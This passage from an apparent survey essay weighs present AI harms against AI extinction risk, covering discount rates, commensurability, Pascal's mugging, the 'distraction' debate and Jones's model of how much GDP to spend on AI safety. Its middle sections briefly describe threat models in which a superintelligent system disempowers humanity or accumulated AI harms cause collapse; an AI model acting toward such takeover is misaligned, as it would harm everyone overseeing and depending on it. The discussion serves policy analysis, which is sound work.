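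A second possible reason is that later people will be richer, which the ηg term of the Ramsey rule already covers. That term depends on growth, which can stop or reverse. Chichilnisky and colleagues observe that unmanaged climate change could leave later generations poor, in which case a dollar would do more good then than it does now. If consumption shrinks by 1% a year, with η at 1 and δ at 0.1%, the discount rate is −0.9%, and a loss of 100 units in thirty years has a present value of about 131.

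Beard and Kaczmarek answer Parfit's complaint that some people will be poor even in a rich future by asking who should bear the cost of helping them. A wealthy Victorian would have had to give up a great deal to help today's poor, whereas a modern billionaire could do it and remain far richer than the Victorian. By the same reasoning, people who grow rich from AI should compensate the workers it displaces, and nobody today needs to save up for those workers. This works only if the newly rich do pay, so a government that doubts they will has a reason to prevent the workers' losses now.

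The third reason for counting later harms for less is opportunity cost, since money invested now can grow enough to pay for later damage. Cowen and Parfit accept this argument when money can make up for the damage and someone will actually pay it. For example, an applicant rejected by biased software could receive her lost wages with interest. But money cannot compensate a person for her own death, and after extinction nobody would be left to receive it. The argument also fails if the government spends the money on something else in the meantime.

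### Arrow's argument from saving

Arrow found the moral case for treating generations alike persuasive, yet he concluded that pure time preference must be positive. He took part of his argument from the economist Tjalling Koopmans. In this part, only the first generation can make an investment that yields a tiny return forever. Each unit it gives up reduces its own welfare by a finite amount and benefits infinitely many later generations. If all generations count equally, the total gain is unlimited, so the first generation should give up more, however much it has already given up.

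Chichilnisky and colleagues reply that this difficulty comes from assuming an endless future. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, and the sum of later benefits is then finite as long as the population doesn't grow too fast. They add that Koopmans began by studying a single consumer's impatience, which is a different subject from fairness between people.

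Arrow's other version assumes a less unusual investment, in which every unit of capital always yields the same return and any generation can invest. With zero pure time preference, the Ramsey rule requires the return to equal ηg, so consumption should grow at the return divided by η. Capital must grow at the same rate, which requires saving 1/η of all income. Arrow cited estimates of η of 1.5 or less, so people would have to save at least two thirds of their income. He called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain", and Ramsey had admitted that his rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

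Arrow tentatively chose a pure time preference (δ) of about 1%, but in his own model this does little to reduce the high share to be saved. That share is (1 − δ/α)/η, where α is the return on capital. If α is 5% and η is 1.5, a δ of 1% lowers the share from 67% to 53%, and lowering it to 25% would take a δ of about 3%. With no pure time preference, an η of 4 would also give 25%. The result therefore depends heavily on a simple model with no diminishing returns, and it is weak evidence for any particular δ.

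Cowen and Parfit answer the complaint about sacrifice more directly. They argue that if people believe no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for its successors, they should adopt that limit as a rule. A discount rate is a poor substitute because it also allows the present generation to inflict a distant catastrophe for a trivial benefit to itself, which a limit on sacrifice would not permit. Arrow did not think his view excused inaction either. Chichilnisky and colleagues quote his 2007 comment that the case for limiting carbon dioxide was strong enough to hold regardless of any dispute about pure time preference.

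Arrow also offered a moral basis for discounting. He held that people have duties to themselves as well as to others, so a generation may give its own welfare more weight than that of later generations while treating all the later ones alike. But each generation can only guess how much of the capital it leaves the next will spend and how much it will pass on. Under Arrow's assumptions, the resulting saving matches what a constant positive discount rate would produce, even though nobody discounts that way. This explains how steady discounting could arise among people with decent motives, but it is less convincing as a justification, since each generation would like its successors to give their own welfare no more weight than that of the generations after them.

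### Ties to people nearer in time

Mogensen defends a related idea that he calls discounting for kinship. Parents may care more about their own child than about a stranger's without believing that the stranger's child matters less. The next generation will be the children of people alive now, the one after that will be their grandchildren, and the relationship weakens with each generation. Caney's argument doesn't address this reason because it is based only on what people deserve or need, regardless of who is making the decision.

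Parfit thought special ties were irrelevant when someone inflicts a grave harm. Mogensen disagrees, using the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. Many people think it would be wrong for the bystander to divert it towards their own child. The example shows that a relationship can strengthen the reason not to harm someone. It gives less support to the claim a polluter would need, that harming a stranger is easier to justify because there is no relationship.

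Parfit also argued that kinship could never support a constant discount rate, and Mogensen accepts this. We owe our descendants the concern we owe to strangers, plus whatever kinship adds, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. At 1.5% a year, Nordhaus's value for δ, the welfare of people 500 years from now would count for 1/1,710 of ours. Mogensen considers that excessive clan loyalty and suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500. At 1.5%, the weight would reach that floor after about 417 years, after which pure time preference would have to be zero.

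The philosopher John Broome objects that a planner who uses a falling discount rate can foresee changing her mind. She might approve a project for the 2100s that planners in the 2090s will want to cancel, even though nobody has learned anything new. Mogensen replies that this would be irrational in one person, but that society in the 2090s will consist of different people with different children.

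The argument from kinship does not seem to apply to strangers. Most people in rich countries are no more distantly related to the future inhabitants of poor countries than to the present ones, so they have no family reason to prefer helping the poor today. Mogensen avoids this problem by asking what all living people should do together. He imagines two mothers who can save two of three drowning people only by acting jointly. Each mother is related to just one of the three, but together they have most reason to save their two children. Similarly, future people are descendants of humanity as a whole, so none of them are strangers to it. Mogensen names AI risk as one of the problems that might call for this collective view. He leaves open whether "the world community" can have reasons in the way a parent can, which is a large gap because his extension of the argument depends on it.

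Even if the extension succeeds, it barely affects the AI dispute, because extinction within ten years would kill people now alive and their children, to whom the ties are strongest. Beard and Kaczmarek, who defend a pure time preference partly because of special duties, likewise conclude that this preference probably doesn't weaken the case for reducing existential risk.

### Should governments follow their citizens' preferences?

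Many citizens care less about the distant future, and some economists think a democratic government should do the same. Arrow and Mordecai Kurz wrote in 1970 that they saw little reason to respect people's preferences about goods today but ignore their preferences about time. Interest rates are one way to measure preferences about time, because they show what return people require to postpone spending.

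Parfit replies that whether a community may discount later welfare is a different question from whether its government may overrule a majority that wants to. The democratic argument addresses only the government's authority, so it doesn't help a voter who is still deciding what to think about future people.

Impatience about one's own life also differs from indifference to someone else's. A person who spends her savings at thirty makes herself poorer at seventy. Chichilnisky and colleagues see no reason why such choices should determine how much people born later count. Interest rates are poor evidence of moral opinion because they come from imperfect markets in which people trade for their own purposes, and people not yet born take no part in those markets or in elections.

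These replies may leave an official believing that her voters are wrong about the future but doubting that she has the right to impose her own discount rate on them. This difficulty is smaller for a danger expected within ten years, since most of the possible victims can vote.

### The chance that nobody will be there

Stern's use of extinction risk as the whole of δ preserves Sidgwick's exception for uncertainty. Chichilnisky and colleagues, including Stern, derive this practice from a thought experiment about fairness, in which someone must choose a policy before knowing which person she will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. With infinitely many people, no such lottery can exist, because equal chances could never add up to one. The economists therefore give each person the same chance on condition that humanity survives long enough for her generation to exist. A generation's welfare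 then counts in proportion to the probability that the generation will exist, with no further discount for coming later.

They assume that human action has a negligible effect on the risk. Their examples are asteroids, supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts and the ageing of the sun. With a constant yearly risk h, humanity can expect to last about 1/h more years, so a policy that permanently halved the risk from 0.2% to 0.1% would double the expected future from 500 to 1,000 years. But an analyst who fixed δ at 0.2% before assessing the policy would use the same survival odds with and without it, and so would leave the extra 500 years out of its benefits. Her calculation would be circular because she would have assumed from the start that the policy doesn't reduce the risk.

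The same AI risk can therefore affect a regulator's two calculations differently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, roughly Hubinger's estimate. Auditing hiring software would not change that chance, so the audits' benefits in the tenth year should count for about a tenth less. If frontier testing lowered the chance to 9%, only that 9% would remain as background risk for both programmes.

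### Weitzman's falling rate

In "Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate" (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that when the right discount rate is uncertain, analysts should average the present values that the possible rates produce, not the rates themselves. Suppose the true rate is either 1% or 7%, with equal probability. The average rate is 4%, but the single rate that gives the same result as averaging the present values is lower the further in the future the harm occurs.

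| Years ahead | Present value of 100 at 1% | At 7% | Average | Equivalent single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 | 51 | 71 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 74 | 13 | 44 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 37 | 0.1 | 18.5 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 5 | almost 0 | 2.5 | 1.2% |

After a century, the 7% case contributes almost nothing, so nearly all the remaining value comes from the possibility that the rate is 1%. A harm of 100 units a century from now has a present value of 18.5, compared with 2 at a constant 4%. This gives economists a reason to use a falling rate, and the reason does not depend on family ties or any view about pure time preference.

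Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that a small change to the method reverses the result. If analysts average the possible future values of a dollar invested today, the 7% case dominates, and the equivalent rate over a century rises to about 6.3%. Economists argued for years about which average was right. Most now agree that something like Weitzman's conclusion holds, though they disagree about why. In 2013, thirteen economists, including Arrow, Nordhaus, Gollier and Weitzman, jointly supported discount rates that decline over time.

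Weitzman's reasoning also applies to extinction. If the yearly risk is constant and equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, humanity has about a 48% chance of surviving 500 years. Using the average risk of about 0.5% would give 8%. Uncertainty about the background risk therefore makes the far future count for more than a single best guess would suggest.

### Stern against Nordhaus

The most prominent test of these arguments came in climate policy. Stern's 2007 review called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus favoured starting slowly and making deeper cuts later. Mogensen attributes their disagreement mainly to the discount rate. The table applies typical rates for each side to a loss of $1 trillion.

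| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| How fast extra consumption loses value (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth of consumption (g) | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate (r) | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Present value if the loss comes in 10 years | $870 billion | $585 billion |
| Present value if it comes in 100 years | $249 billion | $4.7 billion |

The two rates give present values for the same harm that differ by a factor of about 1.5 if the harm is a decade away and about 53 if it is a century away. The difference over a century is enough to decide whether almost any expensive climate policy looks worthwhile.

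Pure time preference attracted most of the philosophical attention, but it explains only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates. The rest comes from η and the growth forecast. If Nordhaus had used Stern's δ and kept his own values for the rest, his rate would have been 4.1%, and the present value of the loss in a hundred years would have been $18 billion, still far below Stern's figure.

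Nordhaus described η as a measure of how much people object to inequality between generations. As Beard and Kaczmarek recount, Stern and Chris Taylor replied that anyone who used a high η for that reason should also support enormous transfers from rich to poor today. At an η of 3, an extra dollar does 125 times as much good for someone with a fifth as much money, so a transfer would be worth making even if over 99% of it were lost. Stern's own η of 1 is also demanding, since the same transfer would still do good if almost 80% of it were lost.

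Nordhaus chose his values so that the overall rate would resemble the returns people earn on investments. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, treat this market-based approach and the ethical approach as the two dominant ways of setting a rate. Arrow accepted that if public spending displaces private investment, the lost return is a real cost. But he doubted that market evidence always favours a high rate, because short-term US Treasury bills, which carry very little risk, earned an average of about 1% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978. Company profits are much higher largely because they reward investors for taking risks.

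"Discounting Disentangled" (2018), by Moritz Drupp and his co-authors, surveyed more than 200 experts on discounting. The risk-free rates they recommended for long-term public projects ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2% and a mean of about 2.3%. For pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, the median 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. Most of the experts did not simply apply the Ramsey rule. Their average answers for its three parts would produce a rate of about 3.4%, well above the 2.3% they recommended on average.

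Despite these differences, more than three quarters of those surveyed found 2% acceptable, and over 90% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%. The survey suggests that Stern and Nordhaus were further apart than most of their colleagues, but because it reports professional opinion, it can't show that zero is the right pure time preference. The choice between 1% and 3% still matters, because a $1 trillion loss a century from now has a present value of about $370 billion at 1% and $52 billion at 3%.

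Most of the dates in the AI dispute are much closer. Even 2050, the median expert's date for AGI, is 24 years away. A $1 trillion loss in that year would be worth about $716 billion today at Stern's rate and $277 billion at Nordhaus's, a 2.6-fold difference.

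## Arguments on whether present and future AI harms can be compared

A discount rate adjusts a harm for its date, but it doesn't convert a lost job and a death into the same unit. Economists normally use money for that, but some philosophers deny that money or anything else could do it. They question whether the two harms are commensurable, meaning that they fit on one scale, so that people can trade one off against the other.

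The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that a common scale can be missing to different degrees. A cardinal scale shows how many times as bad one harm is as another, while an ordinal scale shows only which is worse. A regulator choosing between funding the hiring audit and the frontier tests needs only an ordinal ranking, but she needs a cardinal scale to multiply the badness of a catastrophe by its probability. Many philosophers call two options "incommensurable" only if they can't even be ranked, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

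The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, yet most people don't think it would. The regulator may be in the same position if she can't rank her two programmes and still can't after learning that the audit would protect a few more applicants. Perhaps she knows too little, or "does more good" is vague in the way that "bald" is. Ruth Chang proposes a further possibility, that two very different things can be "on a par", as she thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are in creativity.

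Chang also points out that Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, so music and sculpture can't be wholly incomparable. The same reasoning applies to AI harms, since preventing a million deaths is clearly better than sparing one applicant a week's delay. Any real difficulty lies in the closer cases, and people who reject a common scale for AI harms usually have a more specific reason.

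### Claims of justice

One argument against comparing present and future harms is that present harms wrong particular people. An employer whose software rejects a woman because of her sex owes her a remedy, even if the money would do more good elsewhere. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who doubts that such comparisons have a point, imagines someone who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks that in ordinary moral reasoning the daughter considers what she owes to her mother and her friend, and never compares their overall value. In AI policy, Roytburg and Miller use the phrase "deferred justice" for the complaint that marginalised communities must wait for fair treatment until someone has dealt with speculative future risks. Since nobody can say when those risks will be over, the wait could last indefinitely.

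But a company that recklessly kills people ten years from now will wrong them too, and most of them are alive today. The hiring audit mainly protects future applicants, who are as anonymous now as the future victims of an attack. The objection is much stronger as an argument for compensating applicants whom the software has already rejected.

Chang replies to Anderson that people do sometimes have to compare such goods, and that two things can be comparable without sharing a common property. Someone can also accept a common scale and give extra weight to harms that are unjust or fall on the worst off. If an unjust loss counts three times as much as an equal loss from bad luck, the regulator can still add the two, and the disagreement is then about how large the weight should be.

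### Values with no exchange rate

A more radical objection is that some values can't be measured against each other. Raz imagines someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of having such a relationship. He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more. Someone who accepts the money has chosen a life without that kind of bond, but isn't being irrational. By analogy, a government that would permit discrimination in exchange for a large enough benefit has stopped treating equal treatment as a right.

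This is harder to turn into a rule for spending. James Griffin used the term "trumping" for a relation in which any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. If equal treatment trumped safety, preventing a single biased rejection would matter more than preventing a war. If survival trumped everything else, the slightest reduction in extinction risk would justify any violation of rights, a view Loi and colleagues accuse longtermists of holding. Griffin's weaker relation, discontinuity, requires only that enough of one value outranks any amount of the other. This is easier to believe, but applying it still requires someone to decide how much is enough.

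The usual reply is that a fixed budget forces a ranking anyway. A regulator with $100 million has to spend it on something, and if she declines to compare the programmes, habit or lobbying will determine where the money goes. Boot (2017) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on the difficulty of such choices: for policies serving different kinds of public good, "there seems to be no scale" for identifying the greater contribution.

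The reply falls slightly short, because a regulator whose budget forces her to choose can fund the tests without believing that they are better. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished optimising, which means choosing an option at least as good as every other, from maximising, which requires only that no other option is better. If neither programme is better, the regulator can justifiably fund either. Herlitz, in *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting*, argues that health systems can use this distinction by combining criteria for which treatments matter most with a fair procedure. For AI, that could mean ruling out clearly inferior programmes on the evidence and choosing among the rest through a public hearing or a vote.

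Regulators who choose this way need to be consistent over time. Suppose a regulator moves money from a good audit to the tests, and a year later from the tests to a slightly worse audit. Each move may be permissible, but she ends up with a worse audit than the one she started with. The philosopher John Broome answers that an earlier choice should bind the chooser unless she is prepared to disown it.

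### Probabilities that nobody can verify

The objection to multiplying a catastrophe's harm by its probability affects the numbers more than either of these. Suppose a programme would reduce the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by one hundredth of its starting value, for example from 1% to 0.99%. The table shows what the programme would achieve at different starting probabilities, valuing each life at $10 million.

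| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected lives saved | Value | Present value at 7% if the deaths would come in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800,000 | $8 trillion | $4.1 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 | $80 billion | $41 billion |
| 1 in a million | 80 | $800 million | $407 million |

The result changes ten-thousandfold between the top and bottom rows, while ten years of discounting at a high rate only halves it. A critic can fairly object that if no one knows which row is right, the $8 trillion figure is a guess, and that setting it beside measured wage losses makes it look like a measurement too. The cut of one hundredth is also a guess, because nobody has measured how much a year of frontier testing lowers the chance of extinction. A tenfold error in that cut would change the result as much as a tenfold error in the probability.

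Refusing to multiply the probability of a harm by its size doesn't avoid guessing the probability, however. A regulator who spends nothing on the danger acts as she would if she thought it negligible. She can instead work backwards from a programme's cost to the probability that would justify it. A $100 million programme has to save ten expected lives to be worth its price. If it cuts the risk of extinction by one hundredth, and ignoring discounting, it breaks even when that risk is 1 in 8 million. She may have no idea whether the true figure is 1% or 0.01% and still be confident that it is higher than 1 in 8 million.

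This only partly answers the critic. If the programme cuts the risk by one part in 100,000, the break-even chance rises to 1 in 8,000. A regulator would therefore be right to demand evidence of what the tests accomplish, which is easier to gather than evidence about extinction. A programme that is worth its cost may still do less good than the audit. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest the tension between working on extreme harms and working on well-understood ones may be a central reason researchers have divided into two communities.

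### Very small chances of very large losses

Expected-value theory ranks options by multiplying value by probability, as in the table above. It works well for ordinary risks but can lead to strange conclusions when a tiny probability is combined with an enormous stake. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a number large enough for paying to have the higher expected value.

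Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the difficulty goes beyond expected-value theory. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years that is again 0.1% less likely to work, and so on. Each swap seems worthwhile. After 50,000 swaps, the person dies that night holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

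Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for evaluating gambles must have at least one of three unwelcome features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a big enough gain. A timid theory sometimes turns down an increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

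Expected-value theory is reckless unless there is a limit on how much an outcome can be worth. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that such a limit exists for bad outcomes, because a further year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there have already been many. Timid theories can also make the right choice today depend on what happened in remote parts of space and time that nobody can affect. Reckless theories rate any chance of an infinite benefit above every finite benefit. Even someone who doubts reckless theories will be reckless if she gives them any credence and handles uncertainty between moral theories by expected value.

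These problems affect some arguments about AI much more than others. A one-in-a-million risk is too large to cause them. *Most\* small probabilities aren’t pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent dangers of that size. *Pascal’s mugging* likewise criticizes people for applying the label to anything with high stakes, even when the probability isn't small. An estimated 1%, or even 0.01%, chance of AI catastrophe is an ordinary risk with very many potential victims.

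A single programme removes only a small part of the risk of extinction. Cutting a one-in-a-million risk by 1% lowers the absolute chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million. *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risk to voting in a large election, where one voter is very unlikely to decide the result but may still have good reason to vote.

Counting only people alive today also limits the number of deaths at stake. With 8 billion possible deaths, a chance of 1 in 10^20 is less than a billionth of one expected death, and the regulator can ignore it. A longtermist who counts 10^40 possible future lives gets 10^20 expected deaths from the same chance. The paradox is therefore a serious problem for the longtermist's calculation, but it gives almost no reason to dismiss a danger to people alive today.

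### The structure of the distraction claim

DAIR's reply to the pause letter and much later criticism rely on the distraction claim, that attention to long-term risks draws attention, money or law away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs it from editorials, blog posts and interviews:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies frame the debate around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.
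2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms that AI causes today.
3. So it does distract from addressing them.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the paper examines whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes anything away from efforts to address present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. Technology executives are prominent in the debate, but tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions in their fields while typically playing down risks.

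Inferring distraction from these effects requires the unstated assumption that attention and money come from a fixed pool. The paper rejects this as a general rule but concedes that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing bias from training data may do nothing against the dangers that some theories of existential risk describe.

Some of its evidence is thin. Several points depend on a single politician or company, and the lack of evidence for a causal link doesn't show that there is none. One of its seven authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which the distraction claim is partly aimed at. Still, laying out the steps makes it easier to see what critics would have to prove. For the claim to be a reason to talk less about catastrophe, four things must be true:

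- Concern about catastrophe uses up attention or money.
- The supply is fixed over the period in question.
- What it uses would otherwise have gone to present harms.
- It would have done more good there.

Evidence can settle the first three, and the answers may differ by setting. A regulator's annual budget is fixed, and a legislature has only so many days. A newspaper reader's concern has no such limit, since alarm about one danger from AI may make her more alarmed about another. If a donor who pays for frontier tests would otherwise have funded pandemic research, the hiring audit loses no money to the tests. Researchers can test the causal link in public opinion with survey experiments, and in law with the record of legislation.

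The last condition is a value judgement, and it requires the comparison that some critics say is impossible. Anyone who thinks the two kinds of harm have no common scale can say that money moved from one to the other, but not that this made things worse overall. Such a critic could answer that justice comes first, but that ranks one harm above the other. The argument also works in reverse, because someone who thinks extinction is likely could say that bias audits distract from preventing it. Sætra and Danaher note that if attention is scarce, it might be right to suppress some views about risk. They think the two sides could at least discuss whether it is scarce.

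### Catastrophe from accumulated harms

Other writers deny that policymakers must choose between near-term and long-term harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them, though it acknowledges questions about how to allocate resources. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) gives the most developed account of those connections.

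Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is the familiar scenario in which a superintelligent system abruptly destroys or disempowers humanity. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems a society depends on, until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that today's AI could magnify other existential risks even if no one ever builds a superintelligence.

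Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated media have made public argument almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they are under constant surveillance. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Automated trading had already made markets unstable, and they now crash. People who no longer trust any source of information riot. Governments busy with their own emergencies can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

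One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and she cites the speed with which COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but the world recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. She also accepts that researchers still need to test the hypothesis with simulations. Long chains of events tend to be unlikely. If a scenario needs five steps, and each has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance. Many different sequences could lead to collapse, though, so the total risk would be higher than that of any single sequence.

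If Kasirzadeh is right, fighting present harms gives some protection against catastrophe, as Loi and colleagues also argue. But valuing that protection takes the same arithmetic as before. Suppose the chance of a collapse that kills all 8 billion people is 1%, and hiring audits reduce it by one ten-thousandth, to 0.9999%. The audits would save 8,000 expected lives, but this figure is no better founded than those in the table above. A critic who rejects such calculations for frontier testing can't consistently use them to justify audits. She may not want to, because a rejected job applicant has a claim to fair treatment whether or not unfair hiring makes a collapse more likely.

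One kind of policy is also not sufficient under the accumulative hypothesis. Kasirzadeh recommends two kinds, both of which need staff and money. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, she recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to the rules against nuclear proliferation. For accumulating harms, she wants a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they watch for risks to the whole banking system.

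### Managing the risks together

Sætra and Danaher compare AI risks using a method from corporate risk management, a grid of likelihood and impact. They rate runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact, and bias as extremely likely but less damaging overall. They point out that a chemical company has to prevent spills this year while preparing for long-term changes that threaten its whole business, and that competent managers do both. They recommend that effort be proportionate to the size of each risk and that responses to different risks fit together. After assessing a risk, an organisation can reduce it, pass it to someone else, stop the activity that causes it, or tolerate it.

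The option of tolerating a risk lets a regulator acknowledge the danger of extinction without funding work on it. But she can't use the grid alone to decide how to divide $100 million between a likely harm and a terrible one, because a proportionate response depends on the size of each risk. The company has an easier task because its managers can judge both dangers by their effect on the business, while her two programmes may protect different people. Sætra and Danaher also acknowledge that some critics regard quantifying risk as political and are unlikely to fill in a grid with people whose motives they distrust.

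### Remedies that serve both

Tokson, Arbel and Lin argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024) that the same oversight often addresses both present and future harms. For example, a law requiring government screening of models before release would help officials catch discriminatory systems now and dangerous ones later. Once a law exists, legislators can amend it instead of starting again. Fear of catastrophe may also win support for regulation from people who care little about privacy or discrimination. Tokson and colleagues present these political effects as plausible but don't test them.

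Technical research gives the argument some support. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that most dealt with practical problems such as noisy data, poor monitoring and deliberate attacks on models. They argue that work on these problems is relevant to both current and future systems. But their search ended in November 2023 and left out papers whose contributions were specific to one area of application. A method for auditing hiring software could easily have been excluded, so the review probably overstates how much work on current systems overlaps with work on future ones.

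One version of the argument holds that AI can destroy humanity only with the help of human failings such as greed, carelessness and malice. Since society has reason to restrain these failings anyway, separate work on catastrophe would be almost unnecessary. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* objects that researchers may have to study catastrophe in detail to learn which failings matter most. It adds that if every possible disaster counts as the result of some human failing, the argument is true but doesn't help a regulator decide what to do.

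Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it can go wrong, is the best example of a measure that addresses both present and future harms. Tokson and colleagues note that it can reveal toxic output as well as how much dangerous information a model contains. Both kinds of test require access to the model and the legal power to demand changes. Suppose that establishing this access and power costs $60 million and each set of tests costs another $20 million. Two separate programmes would cost $160 million, and a joint one $100 million. A regulator with $100 million could therefore afford both sets of tests in a joint programme, but only one if the programmes were separate.

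The hiring audit offers no such saving. Tokson and colleagues mention an Amazon tool that marked women down after learning from past hiring, when the company had mostly hired men. An auditor can find this bias by comparing the scores of men and women with similar qualifications. That comparison doesn't test whether a frontier model would help someone make a pathogen, and testing the frontier model wouldn't uncover bias in a simple scoring program that an employer bought years ago. Tokson and colleagues agree that many uses of AI need their own rules, and they see little reason to think work on one kind of risk will hinder work on another. That may be true of passing laws, but once the regulator has her $100 million, every auditor she hires leaves less money for testing frontier models.

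## Economic models of how much to spend against AI catastrophe

A regulator who accepts a common scale for AI harms still has to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk of catastrophe. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what share of gross domestic product (GDP), a country's yearly output, people should give up to make AI less likely to kill them.

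Jones starts with COVID-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity to reduce that risk, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right response to the pandemic, so he also uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over the ten or twenty years before the danger arrives, that is 5% to 10% of income a year. This is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, and Jones built his model to estimate what they should pay when spending removes only part of it.

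### The model step by step

The model follows one typical person through a period of about ten years. She divides her income between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of the period AI either kills everyone or doesn't. She chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − R(x)) β V

Here u(c) is her welfare from consumption during the period, R(x) is the probability of extinction given her spending, and V is her welfare over the rest of her life if she survives. The factor β discounts V because it comes later. (Jones writes δ for the risk, but R avoids confusion with pure time preference.) The best choice satisfies the first-order condition:

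u′(c) = −R′(x) β V

The left side is the welfare she loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is how much that dollar lowers the risk, multiplied by the discounted value of surviving. As long as the right side is larger, she should spend more on lowering the risk.

Jones rearranges this condition so that the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals a product of three numbers. He supposes that raising spending by 1% would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level. He takes the risk to be 1%. A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 times the yearly consumption of an average American, which is $56,000. The product is

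0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

so people should spend roughly 1.8% of GDP on safety. A more exact answer requires an assumption about how the risk falls as spending rises, and Jones uses this function:

R(x) = (1 − φ)R₀ + φR₀e^(−αx)

R₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α determines how quickly spending removes it. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable share, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The catastrophe would come in ten years, the yearly discount factor is 0.99, and the model gives no weight to future generations. Jones also lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million, because a 40-year-old who now has forty years left will have thirty left by then.

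Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. That spending is almost nine times the rough estimate, mainly because the function makes spending far more effective. At the optimum, spending 1% more lowers the risk by about 0.28% of its level, compared with 0.01% in the rough estimate.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
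|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Catastrophe in twenty years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much in number as people alive today | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing uncertain inputs at random from ranges he had chosen, such as 0% to 2% for the risk. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. The simulations show how the answer varies with the inputs, but they are not evidence of which inputs are right.

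### Other discount rates

A yearly discount factor of 0.99 means a discount rate of about 1%, well below the 3% and 7% that American agencies long used. Jones gives no results for those rates. Solving his equation with the value of life held fixed gives spending of 13.7% of GDP at 3% and 9.6% at 7%.

Some spending is still worthwhile at high discount rates because the catastrophe is only ten years away. Discounting at 7% over that time cuts the value of surviving by about half, which eliminates the spending that reduces risk the least. In his equation, the best level of spending reaches zero only at a discount rate of about 17%. The rate matters more when the catastrophe is further away. If it is twenty years away, raising the rate from 1% to 7% lowers the best share to spend from 10.2% to 3.0%.

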